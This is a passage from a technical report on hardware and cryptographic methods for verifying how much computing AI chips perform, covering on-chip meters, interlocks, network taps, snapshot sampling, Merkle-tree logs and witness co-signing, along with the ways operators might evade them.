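Here *t* is the longest time needed to send a full buffer and get confirmation, and *c* is the longest time needed to free the processor and the connection for the job. The factor of two covers an entry that arrives just after a transfer begins and must wait for the next one. In the prototype the limit was 15 milliseconds, and programs ran 6.3 per cent slower on average.

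Like most secure logging, HardLog depends on the machine being trustworthy until a break-in, so its component in the host's kernel is of no use against an operator. Its rule for critical events is still useful, because a chip could block a firmware load or reset command until the logging unit has secured a record of it.

HardLog also pauses programs when its buffer is full, so it never has to drop an entry. This addresses a different failure, in which events go unlogged. *Rethinking System Audit Architectures for High Event Coverage and Synchronous Log Availability* (Gandhi, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) found that existing audit systems are so inefficient that most events in an attack never produce a log entry. On a chip, the equivalent failure is a counter that misses pulses under heavy load, and the remedy is to make the compute unit wait until the counter catches up.

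### Firmware on the chip

The quickest way to add a logging unit is to put it in the firmware of a processor already on the chip. According to Petrie and Aarne, each NVIDIA GPU reportedly contains 10 to 40 small general-purpose cores, and the GSP, which runs on some of them, has access to everything in the GPU. Signals that stay inside the chip are hard to tamper with. NVIDIA also ships the GSP's firmware with its driver releases, so an update could in principle add logging to existing GPUs, if their counters are good enough.

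Only NVIDIA can sign such an update, and outside auditors would struggle to confirm that closed firmware on a closed chip counts correctly. An attacker who disturbs the power supply at the right moment during start-up can also make some chips accept firmware they should reject. The common defence is to repeat the signature check several times, or run it on parallel circuits, and stop if the results differ. The chip should also refuse any firmware older than a version number in its protected memory, so that the operator can't reinstall a signed release with a known flaw.

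### A separate processor on the data path

Petrie and Aarne prefer a dedicated unit. Their proposal, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), adds a guarantee processor, a small computer that monitors the accelerator and signs statements about its use. This processor can be much simpler than a GPU, and its designers could publish the whole design without revealing the accelerator's trade secrets. For parties that don't trust any one manufacturer, they suggest using three guarantee processors from different makers and accepting the majority result.

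In the strongest version, all data and instructions have to pass through a component called an interlock before they reach the accelerator, so the verifier can treat the accelerator as a black box. The interlock doesn't measure arithmetic directly, but much of it can be derived from the instructions. For example, multiplying two 8,192-by-8,192 matrices always takes about 1.1 × 10¹² operations. To check that the accelerator carried out its instructions, the guarantee processor can recompute random parts of the results. Keeping pace with one of the 192 compute units the paper counts on a Blackwell chip would take about half a per cent of the chip's computing power.

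The closer the interlock is to the compute units, the more data it has to handle. An H100 exchanges about 3 terabytes a second with its memory, 900 gigabytes with neighbouring GPUs, and 128 gigabytes over the connection that leads to the wider network. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting the memory traffic would take 11 per cent of the chip's computing power, compared with 0.5 per cent for the traffic to the wider network. That favours putting the interlock on the network card, which data centres can replace without a GPU redesign. But a network card misses work that stays within a group of directly linked GPUs, unless it also reads their memory. NVIDIA's confidential mode currently blocks other companies' devices from reading that memory.

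An interlock can also add up the work behind one model across many chips, which a per-chip counter can't do. Each interlock keeps a list of chips and their operation counts, and attaches the list to any data it sends. The receiving interlock merges that list with its own, keeping the higher count for each chip. If chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends its result back, a single running sum would count A's work twice and reach 5,000. The merged list gives the correct total of 3,000. For a million chips, the list takes about 30 megabytes.

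This would expose the developer in the RAND model who splits one training run into 58 jobs, as long as the data stays in the system. If the developer saves a half-trained model to an outside disk and loads it again as new data, the model's history is lost. Petrie and Aarne would require either an auditor to vouch for incoming data or a long delay on it. If each job could use at most 10²⁶ operations and every reload took three months, a run of 10²⁷ would need at least 30 months.

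A separate unit is easier to disconnect than a circuit inside the chip, so the unit and the accelerator need to be sealed in an enclosure together. Building the unit into the chip would avoid much of this problem, but the paper estimates that such chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer starts work to replace today's chips in frontier AI development.

### Recording from outside

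Rival states may not trust any chip that the other side could have influenced. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes a network tap on the cables into and out of the data centre. The tap hashes all the traffic and sends only the hashes to the verifier, while the operator keeps the data. A passive glass splitter gives the operator a copy of whatever the tap sends, so the operator can recompute the hashes and confirm that the tap sends nothing else. Both sides can inspect the splitter, which contains no electronics.

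*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) describes a design in which the verifier picks some of the hashes at random and asks the operator for the matching data. The operator supplies the data to a sealed facility on its own site, where a trusted computer from each side reruns the declared work and checks that it gives the same output. The tap's logic is fixed, which leaves little for an attacker to exploit. Each side timestamps the hashes on arrival, so the tap doesn't need a trusted clock.

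A tap doesn't count operations, and it can't detect a hidden job whose results stay in the building. Results can also leave inside permitted traffic. An AI model's answers vary slightly between runs, and an operator could hide data in those variations. *Fingerprinting* estimates that a cluster of 200,000 GPUs could leak 40 megabits a second this way, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Software that gives exactly the same answer every time would remove most of that capacity. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* uses the same principle to limit leaks, because the better a permitted computation predicts the output, the less hidden data the output can carry. The approach also depends on guards, cameras and inspections to rule out other connections, and nobody has yet tested the full *Fingerprinting* design in practice.

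Monfared and colleagues try to measure the chip's activity from outside without trusting either the GPU or its host. A remote challenger sends the GPU fresh puzzles and times the answers. Some puzzles involve large matrix multiplications, some need many parallel guesses, and others have steps that must be done in sequence. Another test checks whether data is in the GPU's own memory, which is faster to read than memory elsewhere. If the average response time exceeds a set limit, the GPU was probably busy with something else. Puzzles could therefore support a claim that a chip was idle, which a log alone can't prove. But they use power and computing time, and an operator with a spare GPU of the same model could perhaps use it to answer the puzzles instead. The paper presents the results as indicators of use, not proof.

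Cankaya expects totals of operations to be too coarse for a treaty between rivals, because they reveal little about which models ran or for what purpose. That objection is fair if the treaty restricts particular uses of AI. But the EU threshold is a number of operations, and a meter on the chip is the most direct evidence of that number. An outside recording would still be a useful check on the meter, since an operator who falsified the count would also have to declare work that matched both the lower total and the recorded traffic.

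## Choosing between a running total and an itemised log

A usage log can either keep a running total of the chip's operations or itemise each piece of work in its own entry. The two differ greatly in size and in what information is lost when records go missing.

### The fields in each record

A running-total record gives the number of operations the chip has done since it entered service. No standard sets the layout, but the fields below would be enough, and they total 200 bytes.

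| Field | Bytes | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Format version | 8 | Fixes how to read the other fields |
| Chip identity | 16 | Ties the count to one chip |
| Sequence number | 8 | Exposes gaps between records |
| Total at the start of the interval | 12 | Must equal the end total in the previous record |
| Total at the end of the interval | 12 | The running total itself |
| Start and end times | 16 | Give the interval by the chip's own clock |
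| Firmware version | 32 | Hash of the code that did the counting |
| Previous record | 32 | Hash that keeps the records in order |
| Signature | 64 | Proves that the logging unit wrote the record |

One total may not be enough, because chips work at different speeds on different number formats. An H100 does about 10¹⁵ 16-bit floating-point operations a second, the rate used in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), while Petrie and Aarne give 1.98 × 10¹⁵ for 8-bit integer operations. The EU threshold is set in floating-point operations, so including integer operations would make the total too high. Keeping a separate total for each format would solve this, and each extra format would add 24 bytes.

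Most entries in an itemised log describe kernels. A GPU kernel is a small program that does one job, such as multiplying two matrices, and is unrelated to an operating system's kernel. The log can also cover snapshots, which are copies of the chip's memory, and transfers to other chips.

| Event | Fields in the entry | What the verifier can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel run | Hash of the kernel's code, matrix sizes, number format, start time, duration | How many operations it took, and when |
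| Memory snapshot | Time, memory region, hash of the contents | Which model was in memory, once the operator supplies the contents |
| Data transfer | Identity of the other chip, amount of data, hash of the data | Which chips worked together |

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) calls such entries receipts. A receipt identifies the result the work went into, so receipts from many chips can be combined. If chips A, B and C each sign for their share of a model's training, a fourth statement can give the sum, or just confirm that the sum is below a limit. Running totals can't be combined this way because they don't identify the model the work was for.

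### What survives when records go missing

In the three-hour example from the start of this report, the running total was 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations at 10:00, 2.88 × 10¹⁸ at 11:00 and 4.32 × 10¹⁸ at noon. If the 11:00 record disappears, the verifier can subtract the first total from the last and still find all 2.88 × 10¹⁸ operations of the last two hours. If an itemised log loses the same hour, the remaining entries add up to only 2.88 × 10¹⁸ for the whole morning. The sequence numbers reveal the gap, but no later entry includes the missing operations.

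The total has this advantage only if it is cumulative and the chip keeps it in a monotonic counter. If each record gave only the past hour's count, losing a record would permanently lose that hour's count, as it does with an itemised log.

A running total does lose information about timing when records are missing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) includes among its example rules a halt on developing a model that poses unmanageable risks. Suppose a halt begins at the start of Thursday, and the only surviving records are from the start of Wednesday and the end of Thursday. The total rose by 3.46 × 10¹⁹ operations between them, which is 24 hours of work at the chip's usual rate of 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. The chip may have worked all Wednesday and stopped on time, or it may have idled on Wednesday and broken the halt all Thursday. The verifier could be sure that it worked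 on both days only if the total rose by more than 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations, the most the chip can do in one day at its maximum rate of 10¹⁵ a second.

Even a complete set of totals doesn't show what the work was for. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a developer that claims to use 80 per cent of its computing for inference (running finished models) and 20 per cent for training, when it is using the entire facility for one large training run. The total would be the same in both cases.

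Counting errors, unlike lost records, are easier to correct in an itemised log than in a running total. If a firmware fault makes the device count every operation twice for a week, all later totals are too high, and the verifier can correct them only if records from the beginning and end of that week survive. In an itemised log, the fault affects only that week's entries, and the verifier can often recalculate the number of operations from the matrix sizes.

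### How wide the counter must be

The counter must handle the chip's full speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second. At that speed, a 64-bit counter, which holds values up to about 1.84 × 10¹⁹, returns to zero after 5.1 hours, compared with 12.8 hours at the working rate.

A logging unit that reads the counter every hour can allow for wraparound and add each rise to a wider total. The signed total must not wrap, because that would undo its main advantage. If it were only 64 bits wide and the operator deleted six consecutive hourly records, the totals on either side of the gap might differ by 10¹⁸. The chip might then have done 10¹⁸ operations, or it might have done 1.94 × 10¹⁹ and the total wrapped once.

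In five years, or 1.58 × 10⁸ seconds, the chip could do up to 1.58 × 10²³ operations. A 77-bit counter holds at most 1.51 × 10²³ and would run out about 11 weeks early, so the total needs 78 bits. Petrie and Aarne allow 12 bytes (96 bits) for the operation count in their design. That would last one H100 about 2.5 million years, which leaves plenty of room for faster chips.

Even a 64-bit count of 8,192-operation instructions would last only 4.8 years at full speed, just short of the five-year target. Storing the total as a 64-bit floating-point number would be worse. That format keeps only 53 significant bits, so near 10²³ adjacent values are 16.8 million apart. Adding 8,192 would leave the total unchanged, so the counter would stop recording small jobs.

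### How much space an itemised log takes

Hourly records of 200 bytes come to 1.75 MB per chip in a year. For an itemised log, Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate ten kernels a second at 1 KB each. That is 10 KB a second, or 315 GB a year, 180,000 times as much.

Measurements from working clusters suggest that the true figure could be much higher. *ARGUS* (Zhou, Zeng et al., 2026) describes a tracing system that Tencent uses to find slow GPUs in a cluster of more than 10,000. Each GPU ran between 10,000 and 100,000 kernels a minute, or about 170 to 1,700 a second. The raw kernel data came to 10 MB per GPU for each training step (one update of the model), and the clusters did about 15 steps a minute.

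| What the log keeps | Data per chip | Size after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly running totals | 200 bytes an hour | 1.75 MB |
| Statistical summary of kernels, from Zhou and colleagues | 0.7 KB a second | 21 GB |
| Kernel descriptions, as Petrie and Aarne estimate | 10 KB a second | 315 GB |
| Compact trace of every kernel, from Zhou and colleagues | 105 KB a second | 3.3 TB |
| Raw kernel data, from Zhou and colleagues | 2.5 MB a second | 79 TB |

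The statistical summary is small because training repeats the same kernels many times. For each group of similar runs, it keeps the number of runs and the median and 99th-percentile durations. An engineer can use these figures to find a slow GPU, but they would be a poor basis for a usage log because they omit the order of the kernels and the matrix sizes, which the verifier needs to calculate the number of operations.

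Another way to save space is to log fewer kinds of event. In *FLARE*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that a standard profiler wrote 5.5 GB per training step for a run on 512 GPUs, or about 11 MB per GPU. Their tool records only selected functions and kernels, mainly matrix multiplications and communication between GPUs. Its logs for a model trained on 1,536 GPUs came to 1.5 MB per GPU. A usage log could be similarly selective, since matrix multiplication accounts for nearly all the operations in training. But an operator who knew which kernels the log covered could write a new kernel that did the same arithmetic under another name. A running total from a hardware meter would still include that work.

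At 10 KB a second per chip, a cluster of 100,000 chips produces 1 GB of log entries every second. A cluster of a million would produce 10 GB a second, which is more than a solid-state drive can write, according to Petrie and Aarne. No single device could hold the whole log, so the chips would have to divide up the analysis.

### Logging occasional snapshots

Shavit's design avoids most of this volume by logging a sample of the chip's memory instead of every kernel. It works as follows:

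1. At a random moment, the firmware briefly freezes the chip and copies the model weights in its memory to the operator's storage. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and in a large run each chip holds only a part of them.
2. The firmware hashes the copy. It either stores the hash on the chip or signs it and sends it to a server the verifier trusts, in which case the chip can't resume until the server acknowledges receipt.
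3. The operator keeps a training transcript, which consists of the training data, the settings and copies of the weights from various stages.
4. The verifier later asks for the weights that match the hash, and for a transcript that explains them. Tests on the transcript, which include rerunning parts of the training, check that it would have produced those weights.

Snapshots have to be taken at random times, because an operator who knew the schedule could load a harmless model just before each one. Shavit assumes an average of one snapshot per chip every ten days, which gives a 95 per cent chance of at least one snapshot of a given chip in 30 days. The hashes take up about 1.2 KB per chip per year. The copies would take up as much as 2.9 TB if each one covered all 80 GB of an H100's memory, but they stay with the operator.

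Snapshots are good at catching large training runs but often miss small jobs. A run on 10,000 chips for 29 days would leave about 29,000 snapshots, while a job on 100 chips for one hour would have a 34 per cent chance of leaving at least one. Snapshots also don't measure how much work the chip did between them, so the verifier has to work out the amount of training from the transcript.

A harder problem is that the firmware can't easily identify which part of the memory holds the weights, or determine whether the chip is training a model at all, since the same chips also run other jobs such as climate simulations. Shavit expects that some chips will have to be exempt from snapshots until there is a reliable way to distinguish these jobs. A running total would at least limit how much work could go unexamined on the exempt chips.

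### Keeping the total inside and the details outside

A hybrid design keeps the running total in the chip's protected memory and the itemised log on the operator's disk. At Petrie and Aarne's estimated rate, the details for one hour take up 36 MB. The logging unit hashes these details as it writes them to disk and puts the 32-byte hash in the hourly record with the total, which commits the operator to those details. Each record grows to 232 bytes, so a year of records takes up about 2 MB.

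To check an hour, the verifier asks the operator for that hour's 36 MB of details and compares their hash with the one in the record. The verifier then adds up the operations in the entries and compares the sum with the rise in the running total. If the operator has lost the details, the total still includes the work, and the verifier can treat all of that hour's operations as unexplained.

The logging unit has to collect the details itself. If software on the operator's machine wrote them and gave the unit a finished hash, a later match with that hash would prove only that the operator hadn't changed its account since handing over the hash. Shavit's design does let the operator write the transcript, but checks it against snapshots that the firmware took.

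The hybrid also gives the operator more privacy, because a list of kernels can reveal how a company trains its models. Petrie and Aarne suggest either keeping the details on site, like an aircraft's black box, and inspecting them only after an incident, or giving regulators access after a delay, when the methods are no longer new.

The greatest advantage of a running total is that it limits how much work an itemised log can leave out. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a data centre that records what its chips did, lets a verifier check the entries, and then shows that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run. Petrie and colleagues set a similar test, in which declared work and idle chip time must add up to the data centre's full capacity.

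A measured total makes this test much more precise. Suppose 10,000 chips do 1.04 × 10²⁵ operations in 30 days, and the verifier can confirm entries for 9.3 × 10²⁴ of them. That leaves 1.1 × 10²⁴ unexplained, about a ninth of the EU threshold. Without the measured total, the verifier would have to start from what the chips could have done at full speed, 2.6 × 10²⁵. That would leave 1.7 × 10²⁵ unexplained, enough to hide a training run well above the threshold, even though the chips never did that much work.

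### Matching the log to the question

O'Gara and colleagues distinguish three things a verifier might want to check: how much computing took place, what type of work it was, and detailed properties of a model or its training data. A running total records only the amount of computing, so the other two checks need at least some itemised records.

| Question | Records that can answer it |
|---|---|
| Did these chips do more than a set number of operations in all? | Running totals |
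| Did a cloud customer use the hours on its bill? | Hourly totals with no gaps |
| Did several declared jobs form one training run? | Kernel and transfer entries that trace results from job to job |
| Did the developer train on forbidden data? | Hashes of the training data, with the data available for inspection |
| Did work on a particular model stop on the agreed date? | Snapshots or kernel entries, with reliable times |
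| Is there enough unexplained work to hide a violation? | The hybrid |

Sampling is too imprecise to answer some questions. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats a rule about 90 per cent of a large model's training data as checkable, but not necessarily a rule about all of it, because a small amount of computing could be enough to break the stricter rule.

A running total can also be higher than the figure a rule is meant to limit. Training programs often discard intermediate results to save memory and recalculate them later, which can increase the number of operations by about a third. If a rule covers only the operations that the model's design requires, the verifier needs the log's kernel entries to identify the repeats.

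For smaller developers, the total may be enough. A company with 1,000 H100s would need 289 days at the working rate to reach 10²⁵ operations. If its totals add up to less than 10²⁵, no model trained only on those chips can have crossed the EU threshold, and the regulator does not need to see what the company was training.

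## Linking records with hash chains and Merkle trees

Each record in a log can include the hash of the previous record, as the 200-byte record described above does. Records linked this way form a hash chain, whether they hold totals or itemised entries. A Merkle tree links the same records in a branching pattern, which lets a verifier check one record without reading the rest.

### A chain over four records

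A hash chain follows one formula:

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁, recordᵢ)

H is the hash function, and *h*ᵢ is the hash that covers records 1 to *i*. The chain starts from an agreed value, such as zero. Each hash is an input to the next, so the latest hash depends on all the records and their order.

A toy hash function illustrates this. It adds each record to the previous hash, squares the sum and keeps the remainder after dividing by 997. The four records are running totals of 1.44, 2.88, 4.32 and 5.76 × 10¹⁸ operations, shortened to 144, 288, 432 and 576. The first hash is the remainder of 144², which is 796. The second is the remainder of (796 + 288)², which is 590.

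| Log | Earlier hashes | Latest hash |
|---|---|---|
| Original records | 796, 590, 625 | 739 |
| Record 3 edited from 432 to 290 | 796, 590, 728 | 531 |
| Records 2 and 3 swapped | 796, 520, 826 | 517 |
| Record 2 missing | 796, 520 | 828 |

A verifier that already holds 739 in a signed checkpoint would reject all three altered logs. An operator could easily find a false record that still leads to 739 with this toy function, but finding one that leads to the same hash is infeasible with SHA-256.

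An operator who edits record 3 can also recalculate every later hash, but can't sign a checkpoint for the new chain.

In a usage log, the records' own signatures and sequence numbers would already expose all three changes. The chain also lets one checkpoint commit to the entire history before it. If someone later steals the signing key, they can sign a new record 3, but hashing forward from it won't produce the hash in a checkpoint that the verifier already holds. If the logging unit signs two different versions of record 3, the hash in record 4 shows which version record 4 followed.

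### A tree over eight records

Checking an old record against the latest hash in a chain requires every record in between. Crosby and Wallach calculated that in a log of 80 million events, the proof for a randomly chosen event would average 40 million hashes, or 800 MB, whereas their tree needed about 3 KB.

A Merkle tree hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, repeating the pairing until one hash, the root, remains. In the table below, "1–4" means the hash that covers records 1 to 4.

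| Level | Hashes |
|---|---|
| Root | 1–8 |
| Halves | 1–4, 5–8 |
| Pairs | 1–2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–8 |
| Leaves | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 |

An inclusion proof shows that a record is in the tree. For record 3, the operator supplies the record and three hashes: 4, 1–2 and 5–8. The verifier already has the root from a signed checkpoint and proceeds as follows:

1. Hash record 3 to get leaf 3.
2. Hash leaves 3 and 4 together to get 3–4.
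3. Hash 1–2 and 3–4 together to get 1–4.
4. Hash 1–4 and 5–8 together, and compare the result with the root.

If the operator had altered record 3, the result would not match. Three hashes are enough for eight records, and each doubling of the log adds one more.

The best-known use of these trees is Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for website certificates. Certificate authorities vouch for websites' identities, but one can issue a certificate to an impostor by mistake or under pressure. Public logs let a site's owner find such a certificate. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (RFC 9162), by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, sets out the rules for these trees and replaces the earlier RFC 6962.

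One of those rules puts the byte 0x00 in front of each record, and 0x01 in front of each pair of hashes, before hashing them. Without these prefixes, an operator could present the 64 bytes of a pair of hashes as a record, because that record's hash would equal a real hash in the tree. When the number of records isn't a power of two, another rule gives the left branch the largest power of two below that number and the right branch the rest, so the number of records alone determines the tree's shape.

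### Showing that the log only grew

An inclusion proof ties a record to one root, but the root changes whenever the log grows. The verifier must also check that today's tree contains yesterday's records, unchanged and in the same places. Crosby and Wallach's history tree extended the much older Merkle tree with a short proof that two roots commit to the same earlier records. Certificate Transparency adopted this proof under the name "consistency proof."

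Suppose the verifier holds a checkpoint from when the log had six records and receives a new one for eight. The old root was the hash of 1–4 and 5–6 together. The operator sends three hashes: 1–4, 5–6 and 7–8. The verifier makes two calculations:

- It hashes 1–4 and 5–6 together, which must give the old root.
- It hashes 5–6 and 7–8 together to get 5–8, then hashes 1–4 and 5–8 together, which must give the new root.

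Both calculations use the same two hashes, 1–4 and 5–6. If the operator had changed record 2 between the checkpoints, no single hash for 1–4 could produce both roots. The verifier learns that the first six records have not changed without seeing any of them, and can then discard the old checkpoint.

### What the proofs cost

A chip that logs one record per hour produces 43,800 records in five years. A Merkle tree of these records needs 16 levels of pairing, because 15 levels can hold only 32,768 records. An inclusion proof therefore takes up to 16 hashes of 32 bytes each. At the same rate, 100,000 chips produce 876 million records in one year, which need 30 levels.

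| | One chip, five years | 100,000 chips, one year |
|---|---|---|
| All the records | 8.8 MB | 175 GB |
| Average proof for one record in a single chain | 4.4 MB | 88 GB |
| Inclusion proof in a tree | 16 hashes, 512 bytes | 30 hashes, 960 bytes |
| Longest consistency proof | 17 hashes, 544 bytes | 31 hashes, 992 bytes |

For a single chip the tree hardly matters, since the verifier can download all 8.8 MB and check the whole chain. Crosby and Wallach accept that chains are practical when there are few events or when every auditor receives all of them anyway. For a fleet, the tree lets a verifier check a random sample without downloading the full 175 GB log. A thousand records with their proofs would take up 1.2 MB.

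Earlier researchers tried to speed up chains by adding links that jump over many records. Crosby and Wallach found that a verifier new to such a log can't rely on those links until it has read every record, which removes most of the benefit.

Building the tree takes little computation. Crosby and Wallach's 2009 prototype added and signed 1,750 events a second on one processor core, while 100,000 chips that each write one record an hour produce about 28 records a second.

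Early log servers computed each proof on request. Newer ones publish the tree itself as static files, called tiles, of up to 256 hashes (8 KB). A full tile never changes, so an ordinary web server can deliver it, and the verifier computes the proof from the tiles. Transparency.dev's *Tile-Based Transparency Logs* lists Google's checksum database for the Go programming language and the software log for Pixel phones among the systems that use tiles. For the fleet above, a verifier would need up to about 34 KB of tiles for one inclusion proof instead of 960 bytes, but the server would be much simpler.

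Each hash in a Merkle tree can also include a summary of the records beneath it. Crosby and Wallach give the example of the largest bank transaction. A usage log could include the number of operations each chip did in the hour, summed up the tree so that the root holds the total for the whole fleet. A verifier following any path down the tree could check that each sum equals the total of the two sums below it. However, a false sum near the bottom appears on very few paths, so spot checks could miss it. A verifier that can handle all 175 GB of records would do better to add them up directly.

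### Per-chip chains in a fleet-wide tree

To continue a chain, a logging unit has to remember only the latest hash, which is 32 bytes. To continue a tree, it has to remember one hash for each completed branch, which over five years can reach 15 hashes, or 480 bytes. It makes sense for each chip to keep a chain and for a server to combine the records into a tree. The operator can run this server, because a proof that doesn't lead to the signed root simply fails. Each hour would go like this:

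1. Every chip signs its hourly record, which contains the hash of its previous one.
2. The server adds all 100,000 records to the fleet's tree, always in the same order of chips.
3. The server signs a checkpoint with the tree's new length and root.
4. The operator lodges that checkpoint with outside parties.

One checkpoint of around 200 bytes then fixes 100,000 records. Lodging every chip's record separately would take 20 MB an hour.

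The fixed order matters because an inclusion proof shows only that a record is present, not that every chip has sent one. If every registered chip has a reserved place each hour, a chip that sends nothing leaves an entry marked empty, and the verifier can ask why.

Koisser and Sadeghi (2023), in *Accountability of Things*, built a similar system for smart locks, industrial machines and other connected devices. Each device sends a trusted notary the hash and time of every log entry, along with a value from a continuous hash chain. Every hour the notary builds a tree, publishes the root and deletes nearly everything else. It keeps about 8 KB per device per hour, enough to locate later tampering to within a second. The notary can also issue a receipt, an inclusion proof that another party can keep in case the device's log disappears.

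Those 8 KB are 40 times the size of an hourly usage record, so for running totals, keeping the records themselves takes less space. For an itemised log of 36 MB an hour, the 8 KB could be worthwhile, because the verifier would learn which second of the log had changed and not just which hour. Finding an acceptable notary is the bigger obstacle. Koisser and Sadeghi suggest the manufacturer or a regulator, but the operator of an AI data centre may not want either one to receive a hash of every job, and rival states may not agree on one notary.

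Mih (2026), in *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)*, proposes a draft internet standard in which the operator keeps the log private and releases only signed checkpoints. These reveal the log's length and how often the operator issues checkpoints. Publishing is voluntary, but an operator who publishes must declare the longest interval between checkpoints, so a missing checkpoint counts as an event in itself.

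### Two histories for two audiences

None of this prevents an operator from keeping two logs. Suppose a cloud company runs the fleet and signs the hourly checkpoints. Its customers want proof that the hours they were billed for were actually run, while the regulator wants to know whether the fleet's total usage is near a threshold. The company builds one tree for customers that contains every record, and another for the regulator that leaves the entries for 3,000 busy chips empty, as if they had been switched off.

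Both trees pass every test above. All the chips' signatures are genuine, the inclusion proofs lead to the right roots, and as each tree grows, its consistency proofs work too. The company didn't have to tamper with a single chip. (It could also fork one chip's own log by restoring an old log state.)

Laurie and colleagues state that a log can evade their auditing methods by showing different views to different clients, and that users must therefore treat each log as a trusted third party. Hash chains have the same problem. A hash or root binds the operator to one history per checkpoint, but the operator can still produce more than one series of checkpoints.

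The two audiences can detect the fork by comparing their checkpoints. If a customer and the regulator hold checkpoints signed by the company for the same length but with different roots, anyone can see that the company cheated. If the lengths differ, they can ask the company for a consistency proof. *tlog checkpoint*, a specification for public logs, treats two checkpoints as inconsistent if no such proof exists, and it forbids a log from signing both. But the company could stay silent or report a technical fault, and a missing proof is weaker evidence of cheating than two conflicting signatures. A usage log can avoid this problem by fixing the lengths in advance. With 100,000 reserved places an hour, every audience should hold a checkpoint for exactly 2.4 million entries at the end of the first day.

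Crosby and Wallach show that it is enough for every checkpoint to reach at least one honest auditor, who then demands consistency proofs. Alternatively, the operator can publish each checkpoint somewhere that everyone reads. If there are only two verifiers, such as a regulator and a treaty partner, exchanging checkpoints daily would be enough. If there are thousands of customers, most of whom will never contact the regulator, someone has to compare checkpoints for them.

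### Witnesses and their co-signatures

A witness is an outside party that follows a log's checkpoints and adds its own signature, or co-signature, to each one that is consistent with the last. Customers and regulators then accept a checkpoint only if enough witnesses have co-signed it. The *Transparency Log Witness Protocol* describes the exchange:

1. The log's server sends its new checkpoint, a consistency proof, and the length at which the proof starts.
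2. The witness checks the log's signature and confirms that the starting length matches the last checkpoint it co-signed.
3. It checks the consistency proof. If the log hasn't grown, the old and new roots must be identical.
4. It stores the new checkpoint, and only then returns a co-signature with the time.

The witness has to check each log and store it in a single step. If it handled two requests at once, it could approve both and store the shorter log last, overwriting its record of the longer one.

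A witness holds only one checkpoint per log and never sees a record. This keeps the operator's details private, but it also means the witness can't vouch for what the records contain. Mih notes that the result can be "a perfectly witnessed set of false records", and adds that witnesses can't rule out a second log under another name. Registering the fleet's log key along with each chip's would rule one out, provided that the verifier knows about all the chips.

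The two designs differ on what a witness should do if the starting point doesn't match. Under the *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, the witness reports the length it last co-signed, and the log can try again with a proof from there. Mih's draft requires the witness to refuse and to treat the mismatch as evidence of tampering, never as an error to retry. Allowing retries doesn't weaken security, even against a hostile operator, because a forked log can't produce a valid proof from the witness's stored checkpoint however often it tries. Under the strict rule, a witness that was offline for an hour would have to treat an honest operator's log as tampered with, unless the operator first sent the checkpoint the witness had missed.

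### How many witnesses would have to cheat

A single witness can confirm that the log it sees only grows, but not that the operator shows other witnesses the same log. Protection against forks therefore depends on how many co-signatures a checkpoint needs. Suppose each checkpoint needs co-signatures from *k* of *N* witnesses. An honest witness signs only one version of the log, while a corrupt one signs both, so the operator needs at least 2*k* − *N* corrupt witnesses to get *k* signatures on each of two versions.

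| Co-signatures needed | Corrupt witnesses needed for a fork | Witnesses that can be offline |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 of 10 | 0 | 7 |
| 8 of 15 | 1 | 7 |
| 4 of 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 12 of 15 | 9 | 3 |

A simple majority is a weak threshold. If 8 of 15 witnesses must sign, the operator can show each of two versions of the log to seven honest witnesses and have one corrupt witness sign both. If only 3 of 10 must sign, the operator needs no corrupt witness. For such low thresholds, Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* proposes showing auditors co-signatures from at least eight of the ten witnesses. Three and eight add up to more than ten, so at least one witness must have signed both the customer's version and the auditor's.

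The formula counts independent witnesses, but their independence is easy to overstate. Valsorda's demonstration, a public directory of encryption keys, needs co-signatures from two of three witnesses. Google's TrustFabric team runs one, the VPN company Mullvad runs another, and Valsorda's organisation, Geomys, runs both the third and the log itself. Geomys could therefore fork the directory on its own by showing one version to Google and another to Mullvad, and having its own witness sign both. That is harmless in a demonstration, but under Mih's rules a witness that the log's operator runs counts only as a replica. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* reports 15 witness devices with custodians around the world, but a single organisation, TrustFabric, is behind all of them.

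Public witnesses are still at an early stage. In April 2026, TrustFabric's page on Transparency.dev listed development and staging witnesses, but the team was still preparing its production witness. A compute agreement would probably appoint its own witnesses, such as the regulator, a foreign counterpart, an auditing firm and a university. Each witness would have little work to do, since it only checks a 1 KB proof every hour. The difficulty is choosing organisations that the operator can't influence.

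Even with co-signatures, an operator can hide all later entries from a verifier by presenting an old checkpoint that witnesses signed. The *Transparency Log Witness Protocol* lists this as unfinished work for the people who monitor logs. Valsorda addresses it by checking the times on the co-signatures and rejecting checkpoints that are too old.

### When a blockchain would help

A blockchain is a hash chain that many computers keep jointly, with a procedure for agreeing on the next entry. No single party controls it, so none can easily fork it. Like witnesses, a blockchain that holds a log's checkpoints would therefore expose an operator who keeps two histories.

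A blockchain would add nothing else, because it stores whatever the operator submits. It would also use more resources. Koisser and Sadeghi describe open blockchains such as Bitcoin as slow and expensive. They say closed blockchains, which only approved members run, multiply storage and network traffic because each member keeps a copy.

Parties that already share a log or a set of witnesses they trust do not need this. Even rivals may not need it. Two states could each run one witness and accept only checkpoints that both have co-signed. By the formula above, a fork would then require both witnesses to be corrupt, so each state is safe as long as its own witness is honest. However, either state could block the log by refusing to sign, so an agreement would need a rule for that case.

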